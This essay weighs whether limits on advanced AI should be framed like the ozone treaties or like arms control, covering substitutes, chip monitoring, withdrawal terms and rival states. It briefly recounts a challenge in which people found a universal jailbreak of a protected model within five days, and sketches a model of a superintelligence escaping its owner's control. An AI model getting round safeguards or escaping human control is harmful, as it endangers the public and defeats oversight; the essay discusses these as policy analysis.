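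Chemists could also separate what was useful about CFCs from what was harmful. The chlorine in CFCs destroys ozone, but a refrigerant does not need chlorine to boil at a convenient temperature. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine, can cool a refrigerator without destroying ozone. The useful and harmful parts of AI may be harder to separate. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about a treaty he had drafted with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher (2025) argued that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. If the same scientific skill lets a model design both medicines and weapons, a version that cannot design weapons may also lose much of its value.

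AI companies try to block dangerous uses of their models and keep the rest. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which testers with a strong incentive to succeed spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model. None found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people found such a method within five days. The defences were not reliable enough then to count as a substitute, though they may have improved since.

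Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI, which would try to create a safer substitute by looking for kinds of system whose limits people can understand. They compare this to the change from CFCs to HFCs and from leaded to unleaded petrol. But they concede that there is little evidence yet for the safer designs, and that those designs could not compete with ordinary systems that had more computing power.

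Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, before industry had replaced every use of them, so the lack of a ready substitute does not rule out a limit on AI. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* disputes the common claim that the ozone problem was easy because alternatives were available. It recounts that governments exempted small amounts for essential uses, for a limited time and under review by a technical body. A limit on AI could allow similar exemptions, for medical research for example. But engineers in 1987 knew what a CFC replacement had to do, while AI researchers still disagree about what would make a very capable system safe.

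### Producers, rivals and inspectors

A few companies made most CFCs, and advanced AI depends on even fewer factories. Scher estimated that about three plants in the world make the processors for AI chips, though he called the number speculative. But once a company has trained a model, anyone who copies it needs only enough chips to run it, whereas someone who stole the formula for a CFC would still have needed a factory. Hatz notes that the risk of model theft has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips.

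The AI industry is also much larger. Scher compared a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's market value, then $4 trillion. The two figures measure different things, since a company's market value reflects many years of expected profit. Scher roughly guessed that the AI industry was about thirty times as large as the CFC industry, which would still make limiting AI much more expensive.

AI differs from CFCs most clearly in its military value. This also distinguishes it from chemical weapons, which American officials had decided they could do without. Hatz finds that scholars tend not to regard competition over AI as a whole as an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments could therefore ban some military uses and keep the rest. But limiting the most capable systems would deprive a government of commercial and scientific benefits as well as military ones.

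How much a superintelligence is worth to an army depends on whether its owner can control it. Suppose a government would gain *V* from a system that obeyed it and lose *D* if the system escaped control, and that it expects to keep control with probability *q*. Building the system is worthwhile only if

*qV* > (1 − *q*)*D*, or *q* > *D* / (*V* + *D*)

If losing control would be nine times as bad as success would be good, the government would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of keeping control to justify building the system. Scher makes the same point informally, saying that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its owner too, whereas a bomb gives its owner an advantage. An article in the magazine Persuasion likewise argues that it is in no country's interest for anyone, itself included, to build a technology that could overpower every government's security forces. The argument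 is weaker if a government thinks its rival will build the system anyway, because it would then face the danger even if it held back.

Finke cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, safety research can raise the risk because it encourages developers to use immature systems sooner. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also cites, argue that the superpowers agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would be.

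But a rival's position can change. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay from the climate movement, says that many campaigners long saw China as an obstacle to climate action. China now installs more renewable power than the rest of the world combined. It had commercial reasons to do so, so the example doesn't show that China would accept a limit on AI, but it is a reason not to assume that China will always refuse.

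Inspectors could find the largest data centres fairly easily. Scher points out that one H100, a common AI chip, uses about as much electricity as a home, so a centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. His draft would require international monitoring of any group of more than about eight such chips, worth $200,000 to $300,000. He admits that small centres would be harder to find and that methods for checking what chips are doing are at an early stage. He also wants to ban research that makes AI more capable, and calls enforcing that ban one of the plan's weak points.

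Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz discusses, is more hopeful. He thinks governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear inspections if they focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. Even so, the closest match for an AI agreement is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes inspections of commercial plants. It would not resemble the 1963 test ban, under which each side could detect explosions from abroad.

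### How writers on AI use the precedents

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software, mostly in private hands, with many peaceful uses, while a bomb is a physical object that a government owns. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, makes bold proposals easier to discuss and helps people avoid mistakes. Toby Ord, for instance, argues that AI secrets would leak, as the Manhattan Project's did to Soviet spies, leaving whoever is ahead little time for safety research. His argument counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to gain time through secrecy.

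This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not help much in choosing a framing. The failure of the Baruch Plan can show that rivals reject a proposal that seems to preserve one side's lead, but not that a different appeal would have persuaded them.

Finke compared the withdrawal terms of several arms control and environmental treaties. In most of the arms control treaties, a country that wants to leave must cite "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests. The Paris climate agreement and the ozone treaties require no reason, only a waiting period of a few years and then a year's notice.

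Stricter terms for leaving did not keep every country in the weapons treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year. The United States has also left the Paris agreement twice, most recently on 27 January 2026, according to Zaelke's *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*. No country has left the ozone treaties, although their terms make leaving easy. Countries seem to stay in a treaty while it serves their interests, whether or not it presents its subject as a security matter.

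Finke's proposal combines the two traditions. He assumes a cap on the computing power used to train a model, similar to the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The cap would last five years, while a new organization worked out when governments could safely relax it. He borrows from arms control the rule that a government can withdraw after extraordinary events. It would have to give four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to finish a large data centre.

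The idea of settling the details later comes from the Vienna Convention, which set no limits. Finke wants limits set first, because AI advances exponentially, while ozone loss was slow and roughly linear.

Andrea Miotti has used both precedents to support the same limit. The MAGIC proposal, which he co-wrote, cites the CFC phase-out and suggests banning developers other than MAGIC from training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, starts from the same number but takes principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its preamble refers to catastrophe for "all humankind" and to "international peace and security", a clear humanity security framing. Advocates can therefore cite either precedent for the same measure, so their choice is weak evidence of which one AI resembles.

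The Montreal Protocol had 46 signatories and did not become universal until 2009. Popular accounts sometimes simplify this history. The introduction to Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode with the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon, says that all 198 member nations of the UN signed the treaty in Montreal. The actual history is more encouraging for AI than that version, because it suggests that an agreement could start with the few countries that make the most advanced chips and models.

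*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the ozone treaty's success to scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and help for poorer countries. It warns that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of actors and brings more immediate competition. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) adds that the treaty had a clear scope, and recommends that governments give advanced AI its own track at international summits.

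Others think one analogy or the other misleads. In a discussion on Tom Dlal's page at the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because few plants made CFCs and replacing the chemicals was simple. Another replied that a handful of companies in one country also lead in AI. That is a fair point about the number of producers, but it does not address military value. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, finds some lessons in arms control but warns that stressing AI's military advantages is more likely to speed up the race than slow it.

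### The argument that AI needs a security framing

The comparison with weapons supports an argument with four premises:

1. Preventing a catastrophe requires limits on every country able to build the most dangerous systems.
2. Those countries are rivals and expect military advantages from AI.
3. Health and environmental arguments cannot persuade a state to give up such an advantage.
4. A security framing can.

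If one uncontrolled AI system could endanger everyone, every country able to build one would eventually need to limit AI. A limit in one country could still provide some time. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies kept their present pace, the Chinese companies would need about seven months to reach today's American level.

The expectation of military advantage is real, but it could weaken if leaders came to doubt that they could control what they built.

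History mostly supports the premise about health and environmental arguments. No great power on record has given up a weapon it thought essential because of a danger to health. Environmental arguments have sometimes failed even when the advantage at stake was economic. Tech Policy Press notes that the Kyoto Protocol's exemption for China alarmed American politicians, and that in 2023 the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill disputing China's status as a developing country. Concern about fallout did help rivals agree to end atmospheric nuclear tests, because they could keep testing underground. Health or safety arguments may therefore persuade rivals to accept a limit that takes away little of their military strength.

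The weakest premise is that a security framing can succeed where other arguments fail. Baruch's appeal to survival in 1946 did not win Soviet agreement. If health arguments cannot persuade a state, security arguments may not either, and better inspections might achieve more than any change in framing.

The premise also depends on what counts as a security framing. In the debate on the Chemical Weapons Convention, generals argued about enemies and American interests without asking for emergency powers. Negotiators on AI will also have to reason about security, but this does not require anyone to declare that national survival overrides all other concerns.

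### The argument that it does not

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. A government can regulate its own companies without a rival's consent.
2. Safety arguments are enough to pass such rules.
3. Measurable thresholds let governments tighten the rules as evidence grows, as they did for ozone.
4. Rules in the leading countries would prevent most of the danger.

Governments clearly have the power to regulate their own companies, although opponents will say that regulation helps China. Safety arguments have led to disclosure and audit rules, but not yet to an American law that bars companies from building or releasing dangerous models.

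Thresholds worked well for ozone because governments could count tonnes of each chemical and estimate how much ozone a tonne would destroy. Computing power is a much less direct measure of danger, since better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. If efficiency tripled every year, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations two years from now would match one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ today, which is just below the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU now presumes systemic risk. Miotti's draft therefore provides for a review at least once a year. Tests of dangerous abilities would measure the risk more directly, but Finke points out that nobody has yet specified levels of ability in a way that developers could not game.

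Institutions from environmental policy could help with part of AI governance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests the ozone treaty's scientific panel as one possible model for an international body on AI. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for computing power, with random audits and rising penalties so that following the rules costs less than evading them. Permits could lower the cost of staying under a cap, but someone would still have to decide how high a cap is safe.

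The last premise sets too high a standard for domestic rules. Even for ozone, the EPA expected American controls alone to make almost no difference by 2100, although they did make the later treaty cheaper. National rules on AI could similarly produce auditors, tests and safer methods that other countries could use, but they could not prevent a catastrophe that began in a country without such rules.

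### A division of labour

Safety and security arguments are each strongest where the other is weak, so advocates could use safety arguments for domestic rules on companies and security arguments for agreements between rival states. The research Hatz reviewed already divides roughly this way. Work on domestic rules borrows from the safety regulation of nuclear power, aviation and medicines, while work on relations between states borrows from deterrence and arms control. American policy on chemical weapons also relied on both kinds of argument, with health arguments for the limits at home and mostly security arguments for the treaty.

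But the two audiences overlap. A treaty needs the Senate's consent, so domestic politicians have to accept the security argument too. They may then use it against the safety rules, arguing that such rules are too risky for a country in a dangerous rivalry. Foreign governments also follow the domestic debate, and an appeal to a shared danger will sound insincere if officials tell voters that their aim is to win. For this plan to work, officials would have to present uncontrolled AI as the main threat and explain how each side could check on the other.

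A crisis could also give safety arguments more force between rivals. Chatham House (2026) urges governments to prepare draft agreements and ways of framing an AI crisis that would win public understanding and political support. It recounts that the United States drafted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on HFCs, which warm the climate, years before governments agreed to limit them in 2016. It also says that after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, governments on both sides of the Cold War accepted binding conventions on nuclear safety that their rivalry had previously blocked. But the two conventions they adopted that September dealt with reporting accidents and giving help, and did not require anyone to give up a reactor or a weapon.

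If the United States and China agreed to verified limits on their most capable systems mainly to protect the public from accidents, the security half of the plan would be unnecessary. The safety half would look inadequate if democracies kept responding to serious accidents with disclosure laws, and stopped companies from building dangerous systems only after leaders had declared a threat to survival. It would be worse for the proposal if there were evidence that security arguments for a treaty mostly led to larger military programmes and weaker rules at home, because then safety and security arguments could not be kept separate. Researchers could look for early signs of this by testing both arguments on legislators and officials, and by comparing what governments say in negotiations with the budgets they pass afterwards.
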